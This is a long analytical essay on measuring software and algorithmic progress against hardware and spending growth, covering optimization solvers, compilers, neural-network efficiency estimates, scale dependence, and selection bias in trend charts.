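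Memory limits make it hard to separate software gains from hardware gains in linear programming. In 2008 researchers published a planning model with 29 million variables that no solver could solve. The simplex method was unsuitable, and Koch and colleagues recount that the alternative, a barrier method, needed at least 256 gigabytes of memory, which few people had. The first successful run, in 2009, had to keep data on disk and took 139 days. About ten years later, modern solvers on a machine with ample memory took 16.5 hours. Grötschel's split between software and hardware has a similar weakness, because a typical machine of 1988 very probably couldn't have loaded his problem. Even in 1999, a computer with 512 megabytes could hold a linear program of at most about 1.7 million variables.

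Programmers also design for the machines they have. MapleSat19, the winner of a 2019 SAT contest, solved more problems than any other solver on the new computer, but on the old one it solved the fewest of the three new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect this is partly because it was tuned for modern hardware. Chess programs based on neural networks likewise lose more strength on slow machines than conventional ones do, according to *Measuring hardware overhang*. A weak algorithm, by contrast, can gain nothing from a better machine. A version of the main SAT method of the early 1990s solved six problems on the 1999 computer and four on the 2019 one.

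Better software can also reduce the benefit of better hardware. Extra cores help a solver explore many branches at once, but better algorithms leave fewer branches to explore. Koch and colleagues found that the old solvers finished 2 of 339 mixed integer problems without branching and the new ones finished 25, and extra cores for exploring branches don't help on those problems.

The best remedy is to measure both the old and new programs on both the old and new machines. If the new program won't run on the old machine, the analyst can still measure the software factor by comparing the two programs on the new machine, but should not assume that it would have been the same on the old one.

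### Six fields compared

Grace studied progress in six fields: SAT solving, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimization and machine learning. Where she could compare the two, software gains were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as hardware gains. If these percentages compare numbers of doublings, and hardware performance doubled every two years, then software performance doubled every two to four years.

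The evidence varies a lot in quality. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and Go programs gained about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year for three. Hardware was apparently responsible for about half of each gain. The record for the largest number factored grew by 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time behind the records rose about ten-thousandfold, so the share due to better methods is unclear. According to a document written to win support for simulations of magnetic materials, better algorithms made these simulations ten million times faster between 1970 and 1995, while better computers made them a thousand times faster.

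The SAT competitions offer a cleaner comparison, because the organizers used the same hardware in 2007 and 2009. On the 138 industrial and handcrafted problems used in both years, the best time fell by 25 percent on average. At that rate, it would halve in just under five years. Times improved about twice as fast on problems that had taken over 100 seconds as on those that had taken less than one second. Overall, this progress is much slower than that shown in histories compiled afterwards, and Grace warns that the fields she studied are not typical.

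### Compilers and bloated programs

All of these gains are limited to particular kinds of problem, but a compiler can speed up almost any program without anyone rewriting it, just as faster chips did before 2005. In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting assumed that 36 years of research on compiler optimization had made programs four times faster. That is one doubling every 18 years, a rate now known as Proebsting's law.

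Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, tested the estimate by compiling standard programs with optimization switched off and comparing them with the manufacturer's best results on a nearly identical computer. Optimization made numerical programs 8.1 times faster on average and other programs 3.3 times faster. Over 45 years of compiler research, these gains amount to a doubling of speed every 15 years for numerical programs and every 26 years for the others. The test somewhat understates progress, because a modern compiler does some useful work even with optimization off.

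A 2022 blog post with the same title, *On Proebsting's Law*, used an actual old compiler instead. It compared the speed of a graphics library compiled with LLVM versions from 2010 and 2020 and run on the same machine. The newer compiler's code was 10 to 20 percent faster, which implies a doubling in speed every 40 to 76 years. Programmers had already tuned this library carefully by hand, leaving the compiler less to improve, so ordinary code might have gained more.

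*Moore's Law of Code Optimization* (2015) defends compilers on two grounds. Some compiler techniques later move into hardware, where their gains are counted as hardware improvements, and even 3 or 4 percent a year saves a great deal of time and energy across all the world's programs. Both points are fair, but compiler gains are still far slower than Moore's law. They reach more programs than any other kind of software improvement, but they are also by far the slowest kind.

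Wirth's law is the more pessimistic claim that programs slow down faster than machines speed up. The Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth popularized it in 1995. Moore's complaint about Windows 95 is an example. *Designing a Digital Future* reports that Microsoft's operating systems grew from 4,000 lines of code to nearly 100 million in 30 years, doubling about every two years. But longer programs aren't necessarily slower in proportion. The 2020 version of LLVM took 2.2 times as long to compile the graphics library with optimization as the 2010 version did. At the hardware rate that Koch and colleagues measured, computers became about 4.5 times faster in a decade, so users still waited less time.

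Wirth's law is consistent with the solver results because it compares programs that do different things. A new operating system has more features than the old one, whereas a solver test keeps the task the same. The best method for a task can therefore improve quickly even if people wait just as long for everyday software as they did before.

### Doubling times

The hardware column covers only studies that estimated hardware progress over the same period.

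| Software | Period | Software gain | Doubling time, software | Doubling time, hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver on one planning problem (Grötschel) | 1988 to 2003 (15 years) | 43,000 times | 1.0 years | 1.5 years |
| Mixed integer solvers, versions multiplied together (Bixby) | 1991 to 2007 (16 years) | 29,530 times | 1.1 years | |
| Mixed integer solvers, first against last version (Lodi) | 1991 to 2007 (16 years) | 68 times | 2.6 years | |
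| Mixed integer solvers, best of each period (Koch and colleagues) | 2001 to 2020 (20 years) | 50 times | 3.5 years | 4.6 years |
| Linear programming solvers, best of each period (Koch and colleagues) | 2001 to 2020 (20 years) | 9 times | 6.3 years | 4.6 years |
| Stockfish chess program | 2013 to 2021 (8 years) | 32 times | 1.6 years | 2.7 years |
| SAT solvers in competition (Grace) | 2007 to 2009 (2 years) | 1.3 times | 4.8 years | |
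| Compilers, numerical programs (Scott) | 1955 to 2000 (45 years) | 8.1 times | 15 years | |
| Compilers, other programs (Scott) | 1955 to 2000 (45 years) | 3.3 times | 26 years | |
| LLVM compiler, one tuned library | 2010 to 2020 (10.5 years) | 1.1 to 1.2 times | 40 to 76 years | |

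## Separating better methods from more compute in neural networks

A new version of a solver can run as soon as its programmers finish it, but a neural network must first be trained. During training, a computer adjusts the network's internal numbers, or parameters, until the network does well on a large set of examples. Developers know far more about designing and training networks than they did in 2012, and they also use vastly more compute. Comparing an old network with a new one therefore shows the combined effect of better methods and more compute.

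Researchers separate better methods from more compute by using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an old method's compute would have to increase to match a new method. If the old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain test score and the new one needs 25, the gain is 4. If the gain is also 4 at higher scores, using 100 units on the new method gives the same result as using 400 on the old one. Researchers call those 400 units "effective compute".

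But the gain may differ at higher scores. To reach a harder target, the old method might need 10,000 units of compute and the new one 1,000, a tenfold gain. A single number can't describe an improvement that varies with scale.

### Compute that grows because budgets grow

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing by four to five times a year, or doubling every five to six months. Most of this growth comes from higher spending, although on a chart it looks like a much faster Moore's law. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, put the growth at about four times a year and break it into two factors. The compute a dollar buys grows about 1.5 times a year, and investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times. Better hardware therefore adds 0.58 doublings a year and higher spending adds 1.32, which is about 70 percent of the growth.

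Chipmakers' research effort also rose throughout the history of Moore's law, but a customer with a fixed budget could still buy more transistors every year. A developer with a fixed budget gets only the factor of 1.5. The other factor, spending growth of 2.5 times a year, will end much sooner than Moore's law did, because a training budget of $1 billion growing at that rate would reach about $9.5 trillion after ten years.

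### Three estimates of better methods

Hernandez and Brown measured progress from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. They trained later networks on the same photographs, from ImageNet, and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, with the right label among the top five guesses for 79.1 percent of the images. By 2019 the most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute required had halved every 16 months. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and half as much compute for each pass.

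Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made each unit of compute 11 times cheaper. This gain multiplies with the 44-fold reduction in operations. If training AlexNet cost $4,840 in 2012, the same compute would cost $440 in 2019, and EfficientNet would need only $10 worth of it. Cheaper chips don't change how many operations a method needs, so dividing 44 by 11 would understate the gain from software.

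The figure of 44 depends on some details of training. AlexNet reached 78.8 percent accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping it there would have cut the gain to 30. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that shrank the later networks' adjustments during training, which often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold. The figure leaves out AlexNet's own advance over its predecessors, none of which had reached its accuracy. Progress was faster on some other tasks, such as machine translation, where the compute needed to reach a given quality fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months.

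Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, objected that the measured pace of progress depends on the performance target. An old network can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, so new methods appear to save little. But it may never reach a hard target with any amount of compute, so the saving appears unlimited. They calculated that the choice of target could change Hernandez and Brown's rate by a factor of about ten.

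"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" fits a formula to the published results of many image networks to predict accuracy from a network's compute, data and year of publication. If a newer network does better than an older one with the same compute and data, the difference is attributed to better methods. By this measure, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

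*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much better methods and more compute each contributed to progress in models that predict text. Using 231 models from 2012 to 2023, it found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Projecting that trend from 2014 to 2023 gave an improvement equivalent to 22,000 times more compute. Actual training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so methods contributed about 14 doublings and compute about 20.

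Ho and colleagues themselves had doubts about the figure of 22,000. They had not observed a gain even half that large in their data, and they could hardly have done so, because nobody in the early years trained language models with enormous amounts of compute. They also warned that some methods might save a lot of compute only in large models. Their main formula assumes that a year of progress has the same effect at every scale, but versions in which the benefit of scale changed over time fitted nearly as well, so their data could not show which was right.

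### Why later estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several scores on an index of tests, the paper identifies the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to their compute over time. The median rate of decline across these lines is 16-fold a year. The 60-fold figure is an average that gives some scores more weight, based on the analyst's judgement.

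Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold gain per year from better methods, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50 times. The error bars on the estimates it reviews run from 1.1 to 300 times.

| Estimate | Quantity that falls | Period | Factor per year | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet | 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 | 16 |
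| Erdil and Besiroglu | Compute for a given accuracy on images | From 2012 | 2.5 | 9 |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute for a given loss on text | 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training compute for a given capability | Early 2026 | 10 | 3.6 |
| MIRI, median | All training compute for a given test score | 2023 to 2025 | 16 | 3 |
| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 2023 to 2025 | 60 | 2 |

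The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. Ho and colleagues studied only pretraining, while MIRI and Epoch AI also include later stages such as reasoning training. By one estimate, reasoning training helps about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning models also cost much more to run.

Better data also counts as better methods in nearly all these estimates. Developers now filter their training text heavily and generate some of it with other models. They can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, which is known as distillation. In Epoch AI's example, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the abilities of the language model BERT and took 3 percent of the compute to train, but BERT had to be trained first. MIRI uses "catch-up" in its title because its figure describes how quickly others can match a level that some model has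 already reached, and distillation helps them more than it helps whoever gets there first.

The recent estimates also rest on little data. Developers often keep training compute secret, and tests soon become too easy, so each trend line may pass through only a handful of models. Epoch AI found some that implied a 30,000-fold gain per year. Developers may also tune newer models to do well on popular tests, which exaggerates progress.

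Longer records have a different problem. Parker Whitfill pointed out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) that developers with the most data probably have better methods too, and a regression can't easily separate the two. The estimated rate of progress is the effect of one more year divided by the effect of more data. More data seems to help very little in the observational records, with an exponent of about 0.04, but much more in experiments that hold the method fixed. If the regression underestimates the effect of data, it overestimates the rate of progress, by a factor of about nine on Whitfill's first calculation. Dividing the rate by nine would stretch the 8.4-month halving time to more than six years. Whitfill's figure is rough, and in principle the bias could run the other way.

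*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with similar halving times: 8, 6 and 7.5 months. The first is Ho and colleagues' estimate for pretraining, the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the third is based on the prices of using models. These estimates measure different things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Taking a Transformer apart

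The fastest estimated rates of efficiency improvement are hard to reconcile with the changes engineers made. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find the sources of the gain. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for language models before 2017, processes text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The Transformer, the design behind GPT and most later language models, can access all the earlier tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues built a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, undid one improvement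 at a time (a procedure called ablation), and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the improvements were small. A newer way of encoding each word's position gave a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, gave 1.17. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a steady range gave 1.87. A better optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters, gave 1.67. The choice of schedule for the size of those adjustments made less than 5 percent difference.

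The improvements also overlapped. Based on the product of the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, the modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. For four changes made to the Transformer after 2017, the product was 3.55, but the combined gain was only 1.33. Removing one part at a time from a modern network can exaggerate that part's value. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T Ford engine into a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

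Some improvements are hard to test in a small network, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies. They used factors of 3 for better data, 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens, and 2 for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these give a total of about 76. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is 290 times larger.

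### Why the gain grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes to see how quickly each design improved with compute. They estimated that no model could get its loss below about 1.9 on their text, and they measured how far each network's loss was above that minimum. The gap shrank as a power of compute for both designs, with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer.

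If the old method's loss above the floor is aC^(−α) at compute C, and the new method's is bC^(−β), with β slightly greater than α, the compute-equivalent gain grows without limit as C increases.

1. With compute C, the new method reaches a loss of bC^(−β) above the floor.
2. To match it, the old method needs some larger compute K, where aK^(−α) = bC^(−β). Solving for K gives K = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α).
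3. The gain is K/C = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1).

If the two exponents are equal, the gain does not depend on C. With the fitted exponents, β/α − 1 is about 0.39, so the gain grows by a factor of 2.4 with ten times the compute and by a factor of about 210 with a million times the compute. In the experiments, the gain rose from 7.9 at a loss that small networks reach easily to 29 at a lower loss. Extrapolating to the compute of leading models in 2017 gives a gain of about 77.

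The second scale-dependent change concerned how to divide compute between a larger network and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most extra compute into a larger network. With 100 times the compute, their rule makes the network 29 times larger and uses only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", which introduced the Chinchilla model, found that both should grow about equally, or tenfold each in this example. Following the older rule wastes little compute at the scale where Kaplan and colleagues ran their tests, but it wastes more as networks grow beyond that scale.

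Extending both effects to the compute of leading models in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, gives this reconstruction:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 | 8.5 |
| Better balance between network size and data | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller changes, after allowing for overlap | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Total | 3,360 | 11.7 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the doublings. The rest of the gain, a factor of 2.6 over eleven years, is only 9 percent a year, or one doubling every eight years. A developer with a small budget of 10^16 FLOP would have gained only about a factor of 20 from all the better methods, less than the 32 that Moore's law gives in ten years. Gundlach's later article, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates progress at about 1.6 times a year when network size and the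 amount of data stay the same.

The 22,000-fold gain estimated by Ho and colleagues is 6.5 times the total of 3,360, but the two figures cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues apply the 22,000 to 2012 to 2023, whereas Ho and colleagues calculated it from 2014. If the compute needed halved every eight months for eleven years, the gain would be more than 90,000-fold, so the true gap is nearer to 28-fold. Better data, better tokens and many small improvements might explain part of it.

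### Exponential against one reference, flat against another

Scale dependence has an odd consequence for anyone drawing a trend line. Imagine a developer who invents nothing. Every year the developer trains the same modern Transformer, with mixture of experts, on 4.1 times as much compute as the year before, which is the historical growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues use. The gain over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year by their estimate, while the gain over a dense Transformer, in which the whole network works on every token, stays at 2. Starting from a gain of 1,000 over the LSTM, the two series would look like this:

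| Year | Compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 2 | 17 | 2,660 | 2 |
| 5 | 1,160 | 11,500 | 2 |

An analyst who used the LSTM as the reference algorithm would report exponential algorithmic progress, doubling every 17 months, while one who used the dense Transformer would report none. Both comparisons would be accurate. The first measures how quickly an abandoned design would have fallen behind as compute budgets grew, and only the second shows a developer how much this year's method improves on last year's.

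Growth of this kind would stop if budgets stopped growing, so it fails the test about spending. The Transformer still has an advantage at any given scale, and a developer who trains large models would waste an enormous amount of compute by going back to LSTMs. But one invention in 2017 followed by seven years of growing budgets can produce the same trend line as seven years of steady invention.

Hernandez and Brown's figure of 44 largely avoids the problem, because they held the target at AlexNet's level. Better networks reached it with less and less compute, so growing budgets could not inflate the gain. But the figure therefore describes progress at a level of performance that has long been easy to reach. The most useful baseline for forecasting what developers will gain from new ideas is the best method available when the forecast begins, tested at the scale where developers will use it.

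### How far to trust the reconstruction

The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. Epoch AI criticized an earlier version of the study for extrapolating about five orders of magnitude beyond its experiments, and pointed out that scale dependence might itself change with scale. The total of 3,360 is also very sensitive to the exponents. It would range from 485 to 35,860 if the gap between the exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger and the curves still passed through the results measured at 10^16 FLOP. The upper end of that range exceeds the estimate the study was meant to explain.

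Better tuning might narrow the gap between LSTMs and Transformers a little, because developers spent years learning how best to scale Transformers and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues did check that a two-layer LSTM performed worse than their single-layer one, and their exponent for the Transformer is close to that of another careful study. Other studies give mixed support for their central claim. An earlier study of speech models found that Transformers improved more steeply with compute than LSTMs did, but several others found that changing the design or the optimizer hardly altered the exponent.

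The study also includes no experiments on training data and stops at 2023, before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that capabilities rose in the year before its article, though training compute didn't grow much. It thinks better data explains this rise more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

The total is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. The claim that a few scale-dependent changes account for most of it is better supported, since it held in all the study's own sensitivity tests. How far software could speed up its own improvement without more compute depends partly on whether that pattern continues.

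### Prices, density and time horizons

Three other popular measures of AI progress rise or fall even faster, and each includes something besides better methods.

The most familiar measure is the price of a fixed level of performance. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, cites the 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The survey found that the cost of using a model that matches GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. This is a halving every three months, faster than the 5- to 10-fold annual decline in *The Price of Progress*. Genewein and colleagues cite another study that found an average decline of 13-fold a year across tests of reasoning, mathematics and science.

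These are prices for running a finished model, so they provide little evidence about the compute needed to train one. They also reflect cheaper chips, more efficient ways of serving many users at once, and competition that squeezes sellers' profits, as well as better methods. *The Price of Progress* tried to isolate the methods by looking only at open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to, so competition keeps margins low. It then divided out the falling price of hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the result as a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8, for a test of graduate-level science questions.

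Multiplying 3.2 by the yearly hardware factor of 1.5 gives 4.8. That nearly accounts for a fivefold yearly fall in price, but leaves a factor of about two unexplained if the fall is tenfold. Profit margins can't shrink forever, so any part of the trend that comes from shrinking margins is a poor basis for a long forecast. The full price is still the right number for a business deciding when it can afford to use AI, whatever caused the price to fall.

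Training costs in dollars can mislead in the same way. Hernandez and Brown describe a public contest in which the cost of training a network to a set accuracy on ImageNet fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. Much of the drop came from cheaper cloud computing and from keeping the chips busier, neither of which reduces the number of operations a method needs.

In 2024, Chaojun Xiao and colleagues proposed the "densing law", which is about model size. They define a model's density as its effective size, the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same test scores, divided by its actual size. They found that the highest density among open models doubled roughly every three months. This trend is useful to someone who wants to run a model on a phone, because a small model needs less memory and less compute for each word it produces.

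Doubling density doesn't mean training takes half as much compute, however. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text. If a developer halves the size of a model and quadruples its training text to keep the scores the same, density doubles, but training takes twice as much compute. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, also raises density, but the measure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Like any measure based on test scores, density also rises when developers tune their models to the tests.

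The growth of METR's time horizon also reflects both better software and more compute. Tadepalli cites an estimate by Whitfill and two colleagues that 46 percent of the growth came from better algorithms and the rest from more compute, and uses a range of 31 to 71 percent. Since 2023, the horizon has doubled every 131 days. If software accounted for 46 percent of that growth, software alone would have doubled the horizon every 285 days. The full range gives doubling times of 185 to 423 days, all faster than Moore's law.

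Even the 285-day figure may overstate software's contribution. Dividing growth into two shares assumes that software would have improved just as much if compute had not grown. If the methods behind that 46 percent work better at larger scales, as the Transformer seems to, they would have contributed less without the growth in compute.

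## Checking whether the indicators were chosen to flatter

An analyst can measure a trend correctly, fit the right curve, subtract the effects of hardware and spending, and still mislead people by picking an unusual trend. The choice need not be deliberate, since anyone looking for fast progress will notice the fast examples first. Each row of this table shows how much one choice can matter:

| Choice | Slower result | Faster result |
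|---|---|---|
| Field (solvers, 2001 to 2020) | Linear programs: speed doubled every 6.3 years | Mixed integer programs: every 3.5 years |
| Measure (mixed integer solvers, 1991 to 2007) | First version against last: every 2.6 years | Versions multiplied together: every 1.1 years |
| Problem size (nearest-neighbour search) | 100 items: 15 times faster | 100 million items: about 4 million times faster |
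| Start date (METR's time horizon) | From 2019: doubled every 196 days | From 2024: every 89 days |

The choice of reference algorithm should also be checked, because a trend that looks exponential when measured against an LSTM can be flat when measured against a newer design.

It is easy to find a flattering start date for anything that grows quickly at first. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives the example of a seven-pound baby that doubles its weight in four months. If it kept doubling at that rate, it would weigh a trillion pounds before its thirteenth birthday.

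Analysts can also plot only the record-holders. METR (2026) fits its trend to models that set a record at release: 17 of the 33 in its original series and 11 of the 14 in the revised series, Time Horizon 1.1. It left some models out of the revised series because they were far behind the best when they were released. Selecting models this way is reasonable for tracking the best AI available, just as it was reasonable for Moore to chart the most complex chips, but a curve of records can't show how typical models improve.

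Records also tend to be too high, because a lucky measurement helps a model set one. If the errors stayed proportional to the horizon, they would raise the whole line without making it steeper, but METR's have grown relative to the horizon. The top of the confidence interval was about twice the estimate for GPT-4 and more than five times the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Luck may therefore have raised recent records more than old ones, which would make the trend look steeper than it is.

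Measurement error can make one indicator seem to improve unusually fast even when all of them improve at the same rate. Suppose that 20 indicators all truly double every two years, and that the error in each measured rate has a standard deviation of 0.2 doublings a year. On average, the fastest of the 20 will seem to grow by 0.87 doublings a year, or one every 14 months. Someone who publishes only that indicator will appear to have found a trend much faster than Moore's law.

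Grace gave a similar warning about her own study of six fields. Researchers are more likely to study progress where it is fast and well recorded. Her comparison of software with hardware therefore applies to fields that researchers tend to study, and progress elsewhere could be much slower.

### Collections of rising curves

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known collection of exponential charts. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy on 49 machines, from mechanical calculators to personal computers. By his account, this number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Other charts showed exponential trends in memory prices, DNA sequencing and internet growth. Kurzweil concluded that technological progress in general was accelerating.

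A set of rising curves is weak evidence for a claim about technology in general, because it leaves out the technologies that stalled. Airliners, for example, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Tuomi objected in *Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change* (2003) that even the history of semiconductors, which should have been Kurzweil's best case, did not show the acceleration he described. Kurzweil replied that growth with a longer doubling time is still exponential. That is true, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that growth keeps speeding up. Later data don't support it either. The performance per dollar of AI chips doubled every 1.7 years between 2023 and 2025, more slowly than the yearly doubling Kurzweil reported in 2001.

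Kurzweil also charted milestones in the history of life and technology, from the first cells to the computer, and found that the gaps between them kept shrinking. Critics objected that he had picked the milestones himself. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he responded with 15 lists drawn up by others, including ones from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose compilation of milestones Kurzweil used, argued in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that growth in nature follows S-curves and that Kurzweil had mistaken their early parts for exponentials.

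Using other people's lists removes Kurzweil's own preferences, but not a bias that all the lists share. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. If a historian lists events from 1,600, 800, 400 and 200 years ago, the gaps between them are 800, 400 and 200 years, so history seems to be speeding up towards the present. A historian in 1500 who chose events the same way would have found the same acceleration leading up to 1500.

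*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) charts the doubling times of several AI indicators against that of Moore's law and concludes that many measures of AI are growing faster. But the caption describes the indicators as "selected AI metrics that exhibit exponential growth". Since an indicator had to grow exponentially to be included, the chart can't show how common exponential growth is in AI. Its error bars cover only the uncertainty in fitting each curve, not the choice of curves.

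The chart also mixes different kinds of growth, grouping its indicators into technical performance, research and development, and investment. One of the article's main examples is the compute used to train leading models, which doubles every five to six months, mostly because developers spend more. Elsewhere the article reports an overall score for progress towards general intelligence, which rose from 27 percent for GPT-4 to 57 percent for GPT-5. A score with a ceiling has no meaningful doubling time, but calculating one anyway gives about 27 months, which is slower than Moore's law.

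O'Neill and colleagues use the chart to argue that society may underestimate how quickly AI will change. A few fast indicators make that worry reasonable, but they aren't enough to support their projection that AI will be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030. The projection measures capability by the length of task AI can complete, and O'Neill and colleagues themselves say it remains to be seen whether that trend applies to real work.

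### Sampling before looking

The best protection against selection is to decide which cases to include before finding out how fast they improved. Sherry and Thompson did this for algorithms, because they doubted that linear programming, the usual example, was typical. They went through 57 textbooks and listed every problem that an author had considered important enough to discuss. They then grouped the algorithms that solve the same problem into "families", one of which contains 18 methods of sorting a list by comparing its items. This gave 113 families, whose history they traced through more than 1,100 research papers.

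They measured progress by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n, in the worst case. A method that needs n² steps takes four times as long when the problem doubles in size, while one that needs n steps takes only twice as long. For their hardware comparison they used the improvement of processors on a standard set of test programs from 1978 to 2017. They could calculate rates for 110 of the families:

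| Problem size | Improvement per year, median family | Doubling time | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 12 years | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 5 years | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 2.8 years | 43% |

Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even on large problems. Another 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year. The median family overtakes hardware only on problems with about a trillion items.

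Sherry and Thompson report in their summary that 30 to 43 percent of algorithm families kept up with hardware on "moderate-sized problems". That range covers problems with a million and a billion items but leaves out the 18 percent figure for a thousand. Many everyday problems are closer to a thousand items than a billion, so the 18 percent figure is the most relevant to them. Anyone who quotes the range should include the problem sizes.

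The fastest-improving algorithm families also don't have trends like Moore's law. One of them arranges items in a search tree so that a computer can find the most popular ones quickly. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to about n³ steps, and in the same year two other researchers reduced it to about n log n, which is still the best result. Averaging that year's progress over several decades gives an enormous annual rate. The typical family had only one or two improvements after its first algorithm, too few to form a steady curve. Researchers improved 34 percent of the families known by then in the 1970s, but a smaller share in later decades.

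Counting steps this way ignores constant multipliers, so a method could seem faster while doing much more work at each step. Sherry and Thompson checked this by reconstructing the full number of steps for 65 percent of the families and found almost no difference. Exceptions include the theoretically fastest ways of multiplying matrices, whose multipliers are so large that nobody uses them.

The sample comes from textbooks, and textbook authors may prefer problems with clever solutions, which would exaggerate progress. But the method counts only exact algorithms whose worst case improved, so it misses most of the work that made mixed integer solvers faster on real planning problems. Families that "barely improved" may therefore include problems that computers now solve much faster in practice.

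Researchers may also have made progress by giving up exact answers. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) looks for such progress in 118 problems. The best known is the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest route that visits every stop once and returns to the start. Finding the exact answer for one set of 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate method can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route no more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest.

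Li and colleagues compared the best approximate and exact methods for three problem sizes and four levels of error. In every combination, 85 to 90 percent of the problems showed no noticeable speed-up from approximation. Only 40 percent had any approximation algorithm. Most of the gains were on the hardest problems, where approximation made a quarter to a third of those that take exponential time practical to solve. The study excludes methods that usually work well but have no proven limit on their error, so the results are a poor guide to how much neural networks can speed things up.

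In both surveys, a few problems saw very large gains and many saw hardly any. An average would hide this, and a single example could come from either end. A general rate for "algorithms" is therefore of little use in predicting how fast a particular program will improve, which requires the history of the problem it solves.

### The same discovery at different sizes

The effect of size is easiest to see in a single improvement, such as the change from a sorting method that needs n² steps to one that needs n log₂ n. Suppose that researchers took 30 years to find the better method. The table turns the gain into a doubling time and compares it with a much smaller improvement, from n³ steps to n^2.9995:

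| Items | Gain from n² to n log₂ n | Doubling time over 30 years | Gain from n³ to n^2.9995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 times | 4.5 years | 0.3% |
| 1 million | 50,000 times | 1.9 years | 0.7% |
| 1 billion | 33 million times | 1.2 years | 1.0% |

The first improvement is slower than Moore's law for problems with a thousand items and faster for problems with a million. Both descriptions are correct, and the size of a user's problems determines which one applies.

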